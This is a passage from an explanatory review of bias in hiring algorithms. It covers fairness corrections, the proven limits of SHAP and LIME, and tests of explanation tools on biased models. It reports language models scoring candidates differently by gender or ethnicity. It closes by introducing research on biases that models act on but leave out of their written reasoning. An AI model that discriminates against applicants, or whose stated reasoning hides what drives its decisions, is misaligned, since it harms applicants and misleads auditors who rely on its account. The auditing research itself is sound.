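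Rottman and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both consider it illegal or probably illegal to give a hiring model each applicant's race or to process each group's data differently. Rottman and colleagues argue that their penalty is lawful because the finished model never receives race and applies one formula to everyone. Zhang and colleagues similarly compare constrained training to the long-standing practice of choosing and weighting tests with their adverse impact in mind. *Addressing the so-called validity–diversity trade-off* (Rupp, Song and Strah, 2020) examines the legality of that practice.

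But a rejected applicant could also use Zhang and colleagues' proof. If the best constrained model ranks people partly by how likely they are to belong to a minority, the applicant could argue that the employer altered the results on the basis of race, using a guess at people's race instead of their stated race. The ban doesn't mention training, so its wording doesn't settle the question.

### Telling a language model to be fair

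An employer that rents a language model usually can't retrain it but can add an instruction to each request. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their five models to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements.

The average advantage for women's names fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.07 points to an increase of 0.02, so the instruction could have removed at most about two fifths of the bias. The effect differed between models, with the standardised gap falling from 0.38 to 0.29 in GPT-4o but rising from 0.07 to 0.13 in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers tried only one wording, and another might work better.

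Tan and colleagues tried a different instruction on four smaller models, telling them that identical candidates should receive identical scores. The average gap between the best- and worst-placed groups fell only from 6.7 to 6.1 points. The instruction probably had little effect because the résumés listed different languages and hobbies, so a model could follow it exactly and still score the candidates differently.

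In call grading, instructions to ignore identity lowered flip rates, but the same instructions also told models to answer "no" when evidence was missing. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found instructions unreliable in realistic hiring settings and instead developed a method that edits a model's internal activity.

### Why a correction may not carry over

A correction can work on one measure and fail on another. For example, using a separate decision threshold for each group closes the gap in outcomes but can reverse the gap in errors.

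Results also depend on the task. In the Singapore study, Indian candidates ranked lowest when models compared résumés in pairs, but Malay women ranked lowest when models scored résumés separately. Indian and Malay women ranked above men from the same groups in the paired comparisons but below them in the separate scoring. An employer that chose a model for its small gap on one task could find a different gap on the other.

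The impact ratio also depends on the share of applicants who pass. In the HireVue trial, a penalty of β = 1 left a gap of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of White applicants pass, the implied impact ratio is 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold. If only 10% of White applicants pass, about 6.4% of Black applicants do, and the ratio is 0.64. An employer that raises its passing score can therefore fall below four-fifths, even with the same model and scores that passed an earlier check.

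New applicants may also differ from the people in the test sample. For example, pymetrics constrained its models during training to avoid adverse impact, but Bommasani and colleagues still found it in dozens of positions.

The direction of the bias can also differ between settings. Hiding names would help women where evaluators favour men, as in the web-developer experiment by Avery and colleagues, but in the Japanese trial it lowered women's scores relative to men's. In both cases, hiding names stops evaluators from using them as a cue to gender, but an employer that hides them only to hire more women might be disappointed.

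### Altering models and altering people

These experiments are much easier to run on software than on recruiters, because researchers can reset software and test it again with a different β, which they can't do with a person. Hoffstedde and colleagues made 43,200 requests, and researchers in the rebalancing trial trained and tested 9,702 models.

Some changes do reduce bias in human decisions. Hiding names removed the gender gap among human evaluators in the web-developer experiment. Centralised hiring may also help. Kline and colleagues found smaller racial gaps at companies with central phone numbers, although those companies could have differed in other ways. Rottman and colleagues note that training evaluators and standardising their methods can be slow and expensive. By contrast, a developer can apply a corrected model to every applicant the same day.

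That advantage depends on someone running the tests and checking the results against the right target. Rerunning the health-care algorithm on millions of patients would not have exposed its bias as long as the results were checked against cost.

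## How feature-attribution tools work, and what has been proved about their limits

Selection rates and paired tests can reveal bias by comparing a model's decisions, but employers and auditors often also want to know why a model gave a particular score. The usual tools for this are feature attributions, which assign each input a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. The two best known, LIME and SHAP, work on any kind of model because they require only a way to submit inputs and see the resulting scores.

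### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. It replaces a complicated model with a simple formula that behaves similarly for cases close to the one being explained.

To explain the score of a résumé, LIME treats the résumé as a list of words, each either present or absent. It makes many altered copies, deleting a random selection of words from each, and asks the model to score them. Every copy gets a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls, so lightly edited copies count most. LIME then fits a formula in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. It looks for the numbers that minimise

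sum over all copies of: weight × (model's score − formula's score)²

and it allows only a few words into the formula, so that a person can read it.

Suppose a model gives a résumé 62 points. Without the word "women's" the score is 70, without "Java" it is 42, and without either it is 50. These scores fit a formula of 50 points, plus 20 for "Java", minus 8 for "women's". An explanation like this could have drawn attention to the kind of fault Amazon found in its recruiting tool.

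Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits. The simple formula may be unable to express what the model does. For example, no list of image patches can explain a model that classifies sepia photographs as old, because the tint covers the whole picture. The model's behavior may also be too complicated, even close to the original case, for any simple formula to fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that the random copies also add some uncertainty, so two runs on the same résumé can give different explanations.

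### SHAP

SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1953, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to the inputs of a model.

The idea is to start from a typical score, switch the inputs to the applicant's own values one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the score. Because the result can depend on the order, SHAP averages over every possible order. Let v(S) be the model's average score when the inputs in the set S have the applicant's values and the others come from a reference group, such as past applicants. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

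φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change in score when i is added to S.

In an invented example, a hiring score depends on a degree and experience, and having both adds more to the score than the sum of their separate effects. The applicant has both and is compared with a reference person who has neither.

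| Taken from the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 40 |
| Degree only | 50 |
| Experience only | 60 |
| Both | 90 |

With two inputs there are two orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

φ(degree) = ½ (50 − 40) + ½ (90 − 60) = 20

φ(experience) = ½ (60 − 40) + ½ (90 − 50) = 30

The two SHAP values add up to 50, the difference between this applicant's score and the reference. Alone, the degree adds 10 points and experience adds 20. Having both adds another 20, which SHAP splits equally between them.

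These numbers depend on the reference person. If the reference person has a degree but no experience, the starting score is 50, the degree gets 0 and experience gets 40. The model and the applicant haven't changed, and the model still rewards degrees. The degree gets 0 only because the applicant and the reference person both have one.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three reasonable properties. The values add up to the model's output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. They also showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if its weights are chosen in a particular way. An exact calculation for 30 inputs would involve over a billion sets of inputs, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

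The proof does not specify how to fill in the inputs that are not in S. Interventional SHAP, the more common version, takes them from other applicants, even if the resulting combination makes no sense. Observational SHAP averages only over people who share the applicant's values for the inputs in S. The two versions can give quite different attributions for race.

### Why a zero for race does not rule out bias

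Suppose 100 people from each of two racial groups, A and B, apply for a job. A model uses only their postcode and accepts everyone who lives in the north of the city. Sixty applicants from group A live there and 40 from group B, so postcode acts as a proxy for race. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67.

An auditor adds each applicant's race to the list of inputs and runs interventional SHAP. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the average output is 0.5. Postcode gets +0.5 for every northern applicant and −0.5 for every southern one. Race gets exactly 0 for everyone, because changing it never changes the output.

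That zero is correct because the model doesn't depend on stated race. But every model that never receives race gets the same zero, however large its outcome gap. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the general point that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model and still provide no information.

The auditor can't detect the gap from the nonzero values either. If 50 people from each group lived in the north, both selection rates would be 50%, but the average output would still be 0.5 and every attribution would be unchanged. The auditor would therefore see the same values whether the model's impact ratio was 0.67 or 1.

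Observational SHAP does respond to the proxy. Knowing that someone belongs to group A raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.6, although race adds nothing once the postcode is known. Race therefore gets ½ (0.1) + ½ (0) = +0.05 for group A and −0.05 for group B. This difference of 0.1 is only half the real gap of 0.2, and it could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model uses race as an input. Observational SHAP also requires estimating how all the inputs relate to one another. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino consider it largely impractical for routine use.

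They also cite the 2019 Apple Card case, in which women appeared to get lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an explicit input. A standard list of attributions for such a model would not include gender.

Attribution tools can also make a fair model look biased. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME and several other methods give importance to inputs that have no statistical link to what the model is meant to predict. Suppose native and non-native speakers are equally able on average, but a written test understates the ability of non-native speakers by 10 points. A model that adds the 10 points back produces fair scores. If half the applicants are non-native speakers, SHAP gives language background +5 for them and −5 for everyone else. An auditor might report this as bias in favour of non-native speakers. The model does use language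 background, but both groups get the same average score, and removing that input would create a gap between them.

### Two inputs that are always equal

Attributions can also differ between two models that give every applicant the same score. If everyone who applies to a firm graduated at 22, years since graduation always equal age minus 22. A model that awards five points for each year since graduation then gives the same scores as one that awards five points for each year of age above 22, but an attribution tool can credit the first model's scores to years since graduation and the second's to age.

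For a formula that adds up weighted inputs, interventional SHAP scores each input by multiplying its weight by its difference from the average. If years since graduation has a weight of 5 and an average of six, an applicant who graduated ten years ago gets a score of 5 × (10 − 6) = 20 for that input.

| | Years since graduation | Age minus 22 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | +20 | 0 |
| Second model | 0 | +20 |

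An auditor looking for age bias would clear the first model and flag the second, even though both produce the same outcome gap between older and younger applicants. The attributions describe a real difference between the models, but it would appear only for an applicant who graduated later in life. A 50-year-old who graduated at 40 would get 50 points from the first model and 140 from the second. Observational SHAP would not reveal this difference, because it would give each input +10 in both models.

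Because interventional SHAP relies on combinations of inputs that never occur, a model can depend on an input whose SHAP value is zero for every real case. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed such models in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. The next table gives an invented hiring model of this type. Brackets mark combinations of neighbourhood and school that no applicant has. The other eight combinations are equally common, and the pass mark is 50.

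| | School 1 | School 2 | School 3 | School 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood A | (85) | (45) | 45 | 45 |
| Neighbourhood B | 45 | (45) | (85) | 45 |
| Neighbourhood C | 55 | 55 | (15) | (55) |
| Neighbourhood D | (15) | 55 | 55 | (55) |

All real applicants from neighbourhoods A and B score 45 and fail, and all those from C and D score 55 and pass. School makes no difference to any of their results. Yet SHAP gives neighbourhood a value of zero for all of them and attributes the whole result to school.

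For an applicant from neighbourhood A who went to School 3, the calculation starts from the overall average of 50. Filling in the neighbourhood first raises the expected score to 55, the average of the top row, because that row includes an 85 that no applicant gets. Filling it in after the school lowers the expected score from 50, the average for School 3, to 45. The two changes, +5 and −5, cancel out.

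Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation, but a developer who wanted to hide a model's use of neighbourhood could design one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an auditor can guard against this by shuffling each column of the data separately before running SHAP, so that the combinations in brackets get explanations too. In the table, neighbourhood then gets a value of 20 for the combination of A and School 1. They proved that if an input's SHAP value is zero across all the combinations that shuffling can produce, the model does not use that input for any of them.

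### When attributions do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much broader limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP.

A method is complete if an applicant's attributions always add up to the model's score for that applicant minus its average score for the reference group. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own.

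The theorem concerns questions about how a model behaves near a particular case, such as whether another year of experience would raise this applicant's score. In a model with only one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score minus the reference group's average score. Suppose two models both give 60 to an applicant with five years of experience, and both give an average of 50 to a reference group of people with one year or nine years. Experience gets +10 in both models, even if the score rises by five points a year between four and six years of experience in one model and falls by five points a year in the other.

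The proof extends this idea to models with many inputs. For any two kinds of behaviour near the applicant, Bilodeau and colleagues construct two models, one for each behaviour, that have the same attribution. They adjust each model's scores for people unlike the applicant until the attributions match. Linearity lets them do this for one input without affecting the others.

Anyone who sees only the attribution has to give the same answer for both models. A person who responds to +10 by answering "rising" 70% of the time is right 70% of the time about the first model and 30% about the second. In general,

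chance of being right about the first model + chance of being right about the second ≤ 1

A person who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin also reaches a total of 1.

The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to contain such pairs. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but simple weighted sums are not, and SHAP describes those correctly. The theorem shows that SHAP values alone are never enough to rule out being misled about a neural network, though it doesn't show that SHAP misleads about every one.

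Experiments suggest that the problem also affects models that were not specially built to show it. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, then used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether small changes to that input would affect the output much. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based only on the model's behavior near the case in question, including LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

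Querying the model directly can work better than feature attribution. To learn whether another year of experience helps an applicant, an auditor can change five years to six and compare the scores. This tests only the behaviour in question, whereas an attribution mixes the model's behaviour near the applicant with its behaviour on the reference group. If the output changes, the model certainly responds to the input, but an auditor who tries too few values can still miss a response. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten inputs and a limit on how sharply the output can change, where about 20,000 queries would have over a 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in the inputs shifts the output by more than 1%.

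Paired tests that swap names are also queries of this kind, though swapping race in the postcode model would miss its outcome gap.

### Rankings that change with retraining

Many people who use SHAP look only at its ranking of inputs by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of strongly related inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

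Here a ranking is faithful if it orders the inputs as the model's own attributions do, stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained, and complete if it puts one input of every pair above the other. "Complete" has a different meaning in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

The proof takes four lines, and Caraker and colleagues checked it in the proof-checking language Lean. Suppose postcode and income carry nearly the same information. One training run produces a model that relies more on postcode, and another produces one that relies more on income. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say postcode. If the ranking is stable, postcode also comes first for the second model. But that model relies more on income, so the ranking is not faithful to it.

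The theorem therefore applies only when training can produce both kinds of model. To find out how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if any two related inputs swapped places in the ranking in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% among those with 20 or more. One unstable pair was enough to make a dataset count as unstable, and datasets with more inputs have many more pairs, so the 68% does not mean that most rankings are wrong.

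Instability also requires the two inputs to be about equally important. In a set of 32,581 loans, none of the three pairs of related inputs was unstable, because one input in each pair clearly mattered more. In a breast-cancer dataset, two equally important measurements swapped places 48% of the time.

An audit for proxies can run into this problem. If postcode and income are closely related and about equally important, whether postcode ranks first depends on the random seed, and two auditors who examine separately trained models will disagree about half the time. The reasons given to applicants may also be affected. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, 43% of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

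Other studies have had similar results. *Signal or noise?* tested networks that classify heart recordings and found a correlation of only 0.52 between the attributions of networks trained with different random seeds. Cickovic and Serafino ran 500 simulations with 50 inputs whose true importance they knew. When the inputs were independent, SHAP and LIME recovered the true ranking almost perfectly. When the inputs had a median correlation of only about 0.20, agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 and was sometimes negative. Their test compared the explanations with the process that generated the data, not with the model, so if a model had learned to rely on the wrong input, an accurate explanation of it would have counted as an error.

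Caraker and colleagues propose retraining the model many times, averaging the attributions, and reporting a tie between inputs that the average can't separate. In artificial data, averaging over 25 models reduced swaps to below 1%. Some pairs need far more models. The two breast-cancer measurements still swapped places about 30% of the time with 25, and the researchers' formula suggests they need about 120.

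Ranking postcode and income as tied is less misleading than putting them in an arbitrary order, and it gives an auditor a reason to examine the two together. But the average describes what this kind of training tends to produce, while a rejected applicant was scored by one particular model, which may have relied almost entirely on postcode.

### What the tools get right

These results hold even though SHAP, as Caraker and colleagues stress, computes correct Shapley values for each model. Interventional SHAP only divides the difference between an applicant's score and the reference score among the inputs, taking the missing inputs from other applicants. That division may be useful to a developer, even if it can't be used to predict what would happen after a change.

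The tools can also expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Seeing the predictions a second time may have helped a little, but the change is large.

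In another test, a program that classified online messages as Christian or atheist was right 94% of the time. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. People without training in machine learning then used LIME's explanations to choose words to delete, and the retrained program did better on web pages from other sources.

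In both cases the fault was obvious once people saw which inputs the model used. Snow, for example, is part of the background and not the wolf. An input that acts as a proxy for race is harder to recognise, because a postcode or a school can seem reasonable to consider. Attributions also leave out most of what an auditor needs to judge discrimination. SHAP's calculation doesn't use any group's selection rate, the number of capable people the model rejects, or the employer's reasons for using an input.

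Attributions are more useful once someone has measured a gap between groups. An auditor who already knows that the postcode model accepts 60% of one group and 40% of the other can use SHAP to find that postcode is the only input with any effect. The auditor can then give each applicant a postcode drawn at random from the whole pool and rerun the model. Both groups' selection rates should be about 50%, which would confirm that the gap comes through postcode. The auditor would have to look at the job itself to judge whether the employer has a good reason to prefer people from the north of the city, such as a night shift that ends after the last bus to the south.

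## Tests of explanation tools on models known to be biased

An auditor who runs SHAP on an employer's model usually can't check whether the explanation is right, because nobody knows exactly why the model gave each score. Researchers therefore test explanation tools on models whose bias they already know, to see whether the tool reports it. To establish the bias, they can plant a misleading cue in the training data, measure an outcome gap between groups, or change a cue to a person's group and record which decisions change. A good test also includes a model without the bias, because a tool that reports bias in every model would pass a test that used only biased ones.

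### Planted cues

An early test of this kind, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), used medical images and pictures of dogs. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto X-rays of children's hands from one age group, so that models learned to treat the tag as a sign of age. Other models learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved into the class linked to the cue, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

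Four attribution tools, none of them LIME or SHAP, usually highlighted the tag when an X-ray had one, but they did much worse with the blur. They gave no clear warning when the researchers examined only images without the tag, as someone who didn't suspect it might do. They also often highlighted the tag for normal models that ignored it, a false alarm. In a related study of 200 people, participants who had not been told about possible cues did not reliably reject the faulty models, whichever tool they used.

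*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to score the tools and argued that some may detect unsuspected cues after all. This matters for hiring because an auditor who knows to check gender may not think to check a robotics club.

### Tools that disagree

Different tools can give different explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six tools, including LIME and SHAP. One of their measures is the overlap between two tools' lists of the k most important inputs:

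feature agreement = inputs on both lists / k

A stricter measure counts an input only if it has the same rank on both lists. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of tools scored below 0.1 on this measure for the top 11 words. Agreement was better on the COMPAS data, but those records have only seven inputs, so any two lists of five must share at least three, and feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. When the researchers compared rankings of all seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of tools ranked them in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.

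In interviews, 21 of 25 data scientists said they had often run into disagreements between explanation tools. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either settled the disagreement by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite tool, or did not know how to settle it.

LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure slightly different things. But *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that some tools add their own bias. Some showed preferences for certain words that others did not, whereas a preference that came only from the model would have appeared in every tool. The quality of explanations can also differ between groups. Dhaini, Erdogan and Kasneci (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, found significant gender differences in how faithful and stable attributions were across three tasks and five language models.

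### Comparing explanations between groups

Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed recent test on records about people, in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*. They trained models to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, using US census data from 1994 and data from California and Louisiana from 2023. They also ran tests on the COMPAS data. They explained the model's output for individual members of each group, averaged the explanations within the group, and compared the averages.

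The table covers the three income models. The last two columns show how much more favourable the average attribution to sex was for men than for women, and how much more favourable the average attribution to race was for White people than for Black people.

| | Gap in favourable predictions | Gap after retraining without the attribute | LIME difference | SHAP difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 1994 data | 16.5 points | 15.2 points | 0.132 | 0.014 |
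| Sex, California | 10.8 points | 6.4 points | 0.116 | 0.076 |
| Sex, Louisiana | 25.6 points | 12.9 points | 0.216 | 0.194 |
| Race, 1994 data | 9.9 points | 10.2 points | 0.002 | −0.092 |
| Race, California | 13.7 points | 12.4 points | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| Race, Louisiana | 26.1 points | 15.5 points | 0.095 | 0.085 |

In both tools' explanations, sex counted in men's favour, and the differences were largest for Louisiana, which also had the largest gaps. Papanikou and colleagues conclude that explanations could help detect bias. The tools did less well on race. In California the racial gap was larger than the gap between men and women, but LIME gave only a small difference for race and SHAP gave none. In the 1994 data, SHAP's difference for race had the wrong sign.

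The California model may have made little direct use of race, as the tools indicated. Retraining it without race barely changed the gap, which suggests that most of the gap came through other inputs. But a retrained model can also shift weight onto proxies for the removed input. When the researchers removed sex from the 1994 data, for example, SHAP's attributions moved to marital status and to a "relationship" input with values such as husband and wife.

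A third tool, DiCE, looks for a small set of changes that would turn a rejection into an acceptance. In the 1994 data, its suggestions included a change of race 66 percentage points more often for Black people than for White people. LIME had found almost no difference. Changing only race in each record and counting the decisions that changed would have helped show which tool was more accurate.

An auditor can also miss bias by ignoring plus and minus signs when averaging the explanations. Suppose sex adds 0.07 to every man's score and subtracts 0.07 from every woman's. Without the signs, the average is 0.07 for both groups, which hides the bias. Papanikou and colleagues found this effect in the 1994 data.

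The researchers also had to choose whose decisions to explain, and for the comparison in the table they explained only favourable predictions. This can hide a proxy, as in the earlier example of a model that accepts everyone from the north of the city. All the accepted applicants live in the north, so postcode gets +0.5 for each of them and the two groups look identical. Among all applicants, however, postcode averages +0.1 in group A and −0.1 in group B, and the difference of 0.2 equals the gap in selection rates.

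SHAP values add up to the model's output, so if an auditor explains every decision, the differences between two groups' average SHAP values add up to the outcome gap. Comparing these averages can therefore show which inputs contribute to the gap. But the auditor must know each applicant's group to make the comparison, and with that information can calculate the gap without SHAP.

Every model in the study had a significant gap in favourable predictions, so the results don't show how often the tools would raise a false alarm. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) made the missing comparison on artificial data, between a model that used an input related to group membership and one that ignored that input even though it was in the data. A separate program tried to guess each person's group from the attributions, which should be possible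 only if the model treats the groups differently. This method distinguished the two models. In a similar test, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that the method gave steadier results with SHAP than with LIME.

### Finding the biased decisions

A rejected applicant needs to know about their own decision rather than a group average. Ruggeri, Dethise and Canini (2023), in *On Detecting Biased Predictions with Post-hoc Explanation Methods*, tested whether LIME, SHAP and a third tool, Anchors, could identify individual biased predictions. They used neural networks trained on the 1994 census data and on German credit records. To determine which predictions were biased, they changed each person's sex and swapped "husband" and "wife" where a record contained either word. This changed 386 of 8,257 income predictions and 28 of 200 credit predictions in the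 test sets.

The tools were useful for finding overall patterns. LIME, for instance, consistently listed being male as a factor in favour of a high-income prediction. But neither LIME nor Anchors could separate the 386 biased predictions from the rest. SHAP could pick out some of them, mainly because they had unusually large values for hours worked. An auditor who didn't already know which predictions had changed would have little reason to look for sex bias there. None of the tools could identify bias under a second definition, in which similar people get different predictions.

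Such failures happen partly because an attribution doesn't show how close a decision was. Suppose a hiring model starts everyone at 30 points, subtracts 4 for women, adjusts for experience, and accepts anyone with at least 50.

| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to sex | −4 | −4 |
| Attribution to experience | −6 | +22 |
| Score | 20 | 48 |
| Sex as a share of all attributions, ignoring signs | 40% | 15% |
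| Score without the penalty | 24 (rejected) | 52 (accepted) |

An auditor who ranks decisions by the share of each that is due to sex will review the first woman's decision before the second's, even though only the second woman lost a job because of her sex.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) measured this problem on the 1994 census data. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a decision that depends on a protected attribute above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Ranking by the share of attributions scored 0.265, much worse than guessing. Replacing the protected attributes with those of the favoured group and ranking by the change in the model's score reached 0.963, partly because the same replacement defined which decisions counted as biased.

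Attributions did better in a test on text. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tried 16 variants of attribution tools on models that detect hate speech. They replaced words such as "black" or "Muslim" with words for other groups and recorded how much each prediction changed. They then checked whether the tools had given those words large attributions in the predictions that changed most.

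The best tools detected the bias, including one of the simplest, which deletes a word and measures the effect. In one test of 4,000 predictions, another good tool flagged the half with the largest attributions. Changing the group shifted the model's probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in that half and 0.09 in the other. Some versions of the same tools did much worse, especially those that depended on getting the direction of a word's effect right.

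The researchers had chosen the words that the tools checked. A résumé screener that penalises applicants for mentioning baking or for their postcode would pass the same check if the auditor's list contained only words for gender and race.

### Choosing the fairest model

An employer might also use explanations to choose between models, by picking the one with the smallest attributions to gender. Wang and colleagues tested this idea on standard models and versions that developers had tried to make less biased. No tool was consistently as good at ranking the models by bias as swapping the group words in a few hundred examples and measuring how the output changed. The swapping test also often takes less computing. Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias also alter the attributions, which makes them hard to compare between models.

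Even swapping words, like the attributions, did no better than chance at predicting which models would have the smallest gaps between groups in accuracy or error rates, so an employer that wants equal error rates has to measure them for each group.

Ruggeri and colleagues' results show a similar conflict. When they trained a model on data with equal numbers of men and women and equal shares of high earners in each group, the outcome gap was small. But changing people's sex in the inputs altered 1,486 of its predictions, compared with 386 for the model trained on the original data.

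### Explaining a model and explaining the world

A correct explanation of a model can still mislead someone who reads it as a fact about people. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed how business researchers use explanation tools of this kind. Many of the researchers treat an explanation of a model as evidence about the data, such as whether a factor raises or lowers an outcome, and how strongly.

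The census models show why this is a mistake. If SHAP gives "husband" a large positive value, the model predicts higher incomes for husbands, but that doesn't mean marriage raises a man's pay. Husbands may be older, or the input may be a proxy for sex. An equally accurate model could use age or sex instead, and SHAP would then give different values for the same people. The review concludes that an explanation is one of many hypotheses that fit the data.

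An auditor can blame the wrong thing when an explanation tool reveals a bias but not its cause. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, discuss an algorithm that Austria's public employment service designed to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. The algorithm gave negative weight to being a woman and to having care responsibilities. An explanation tool could reveal those weights, but not whether they came from faulty data or from an accurate record of a labour market in which women have worse chances. A developer can correct faulty data. If the record is accurate, the problem lies partly in the labour market and partly in how the service uses the prediction. Under the original design, it gave no support to people with the lowest predicted chances.

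### Raising suspicions and certifying fairness

These tests support using explanation tools to form suspicions. An auditor who sees a large attribution to "husband" has reason to change it to "wife" and count the decisions that change. One who sees a large attribution to postcode has reason to compare selection rates across postcodes and groups. If the suspicion is wrong, the follow-up test should show that, and only a little computing time is lost.

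A small attribution to a protected attribute is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) trained a neural network on the 1994 census data and found that race had an average SHAP importance of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education. Yet one racial group's rate of favourable predictions was only 56% of the other's. The exact ratio is uncertain because their software divides racial categories into two groups rather crudely, but a report that listed only the most important inputs would not have revealed any racial gap.

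A biased model can produce explanations that look harmless, according to a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They conclude that tools applied to a finished model cannot certify that its reasoning is fair. A vendor that offers a SHAP chart as proof of fairness should therefore also supply selection rates for each job and the results of paired tests, including the number of pairs.

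## What a model's written reasoning and internal activity reveal

Attribution tools and paired tests need only a model's inputs and outputs. An auditor of a large language model may have three other kinds of evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, anyone can record its activations, the numbers computed inside it as it processes a résumé. Someone who holds the training data can try to work out which examples led to a preference. All three can help reveal bias, but they can also fail to show it.

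### Why influence is hard to trace

A neural network processes its input in layers, each containing many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products, and passes a result to the next layer. Large models have millions of neurons, but an example with two is enough to show one of the difficulties.

Suppose a hiring network starts every applicant at 60 points. Two neurons each output 1 if the résumé has a woman's name and 0 if it doesn't. The last layer adds the two outputs, caps the total at 1, and subtracts ten times the result:

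score = 60 − 10 × min(neuron 1 + neuron 2, 1)

| | Man's name | Woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Both neurons on | 60 | 50 |
| Neuron 1 off | 60 | 50 |
| Neuron 2 off | 60 | 50 |
| Both neurons off | 60 | 60 |

If either of two neurons can apply the same penalty on its own, switching off one at a time changes no scores, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that neither matters. The penalty disappears only when both are off. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three.

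Inputs can also interact, as the degree and experience did in the SHAP example. If a network penalises only women with an employment gap, removing either the woman's name or the gap removes the whole penalty, so there is no single right way to divide the penalty between the two.

Information about gender may also be spread over many neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard explanation that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by recording each concept as a pattern across many of them. Researchers call such a pattern a direction. One neuron can take part in several unrelated patterns, so its activity is hard to interpret on its own.

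A hiring model rarely learns to prefer men from a single résumé in its training data. If 10,000 past decisions each contributed a little to that preference, deleting any one of them would barely change it.

Tracing influence can also take a lot of work. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a 2025 post by the AI company Anthropic, people needed a few hours to understand what the company's tools showed for a prompt of only tens of words. A résumé and a job advertisement together are often much longer, at a thousand words or more.

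### Factors missing from the written reasoning

Reading what a model writes before its answer is much easier than examining its internal activity. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested how much that text leaves out. They looked for unverbalized biases, factors that shift a model's decisions but are not mentioned in its written reasoning.

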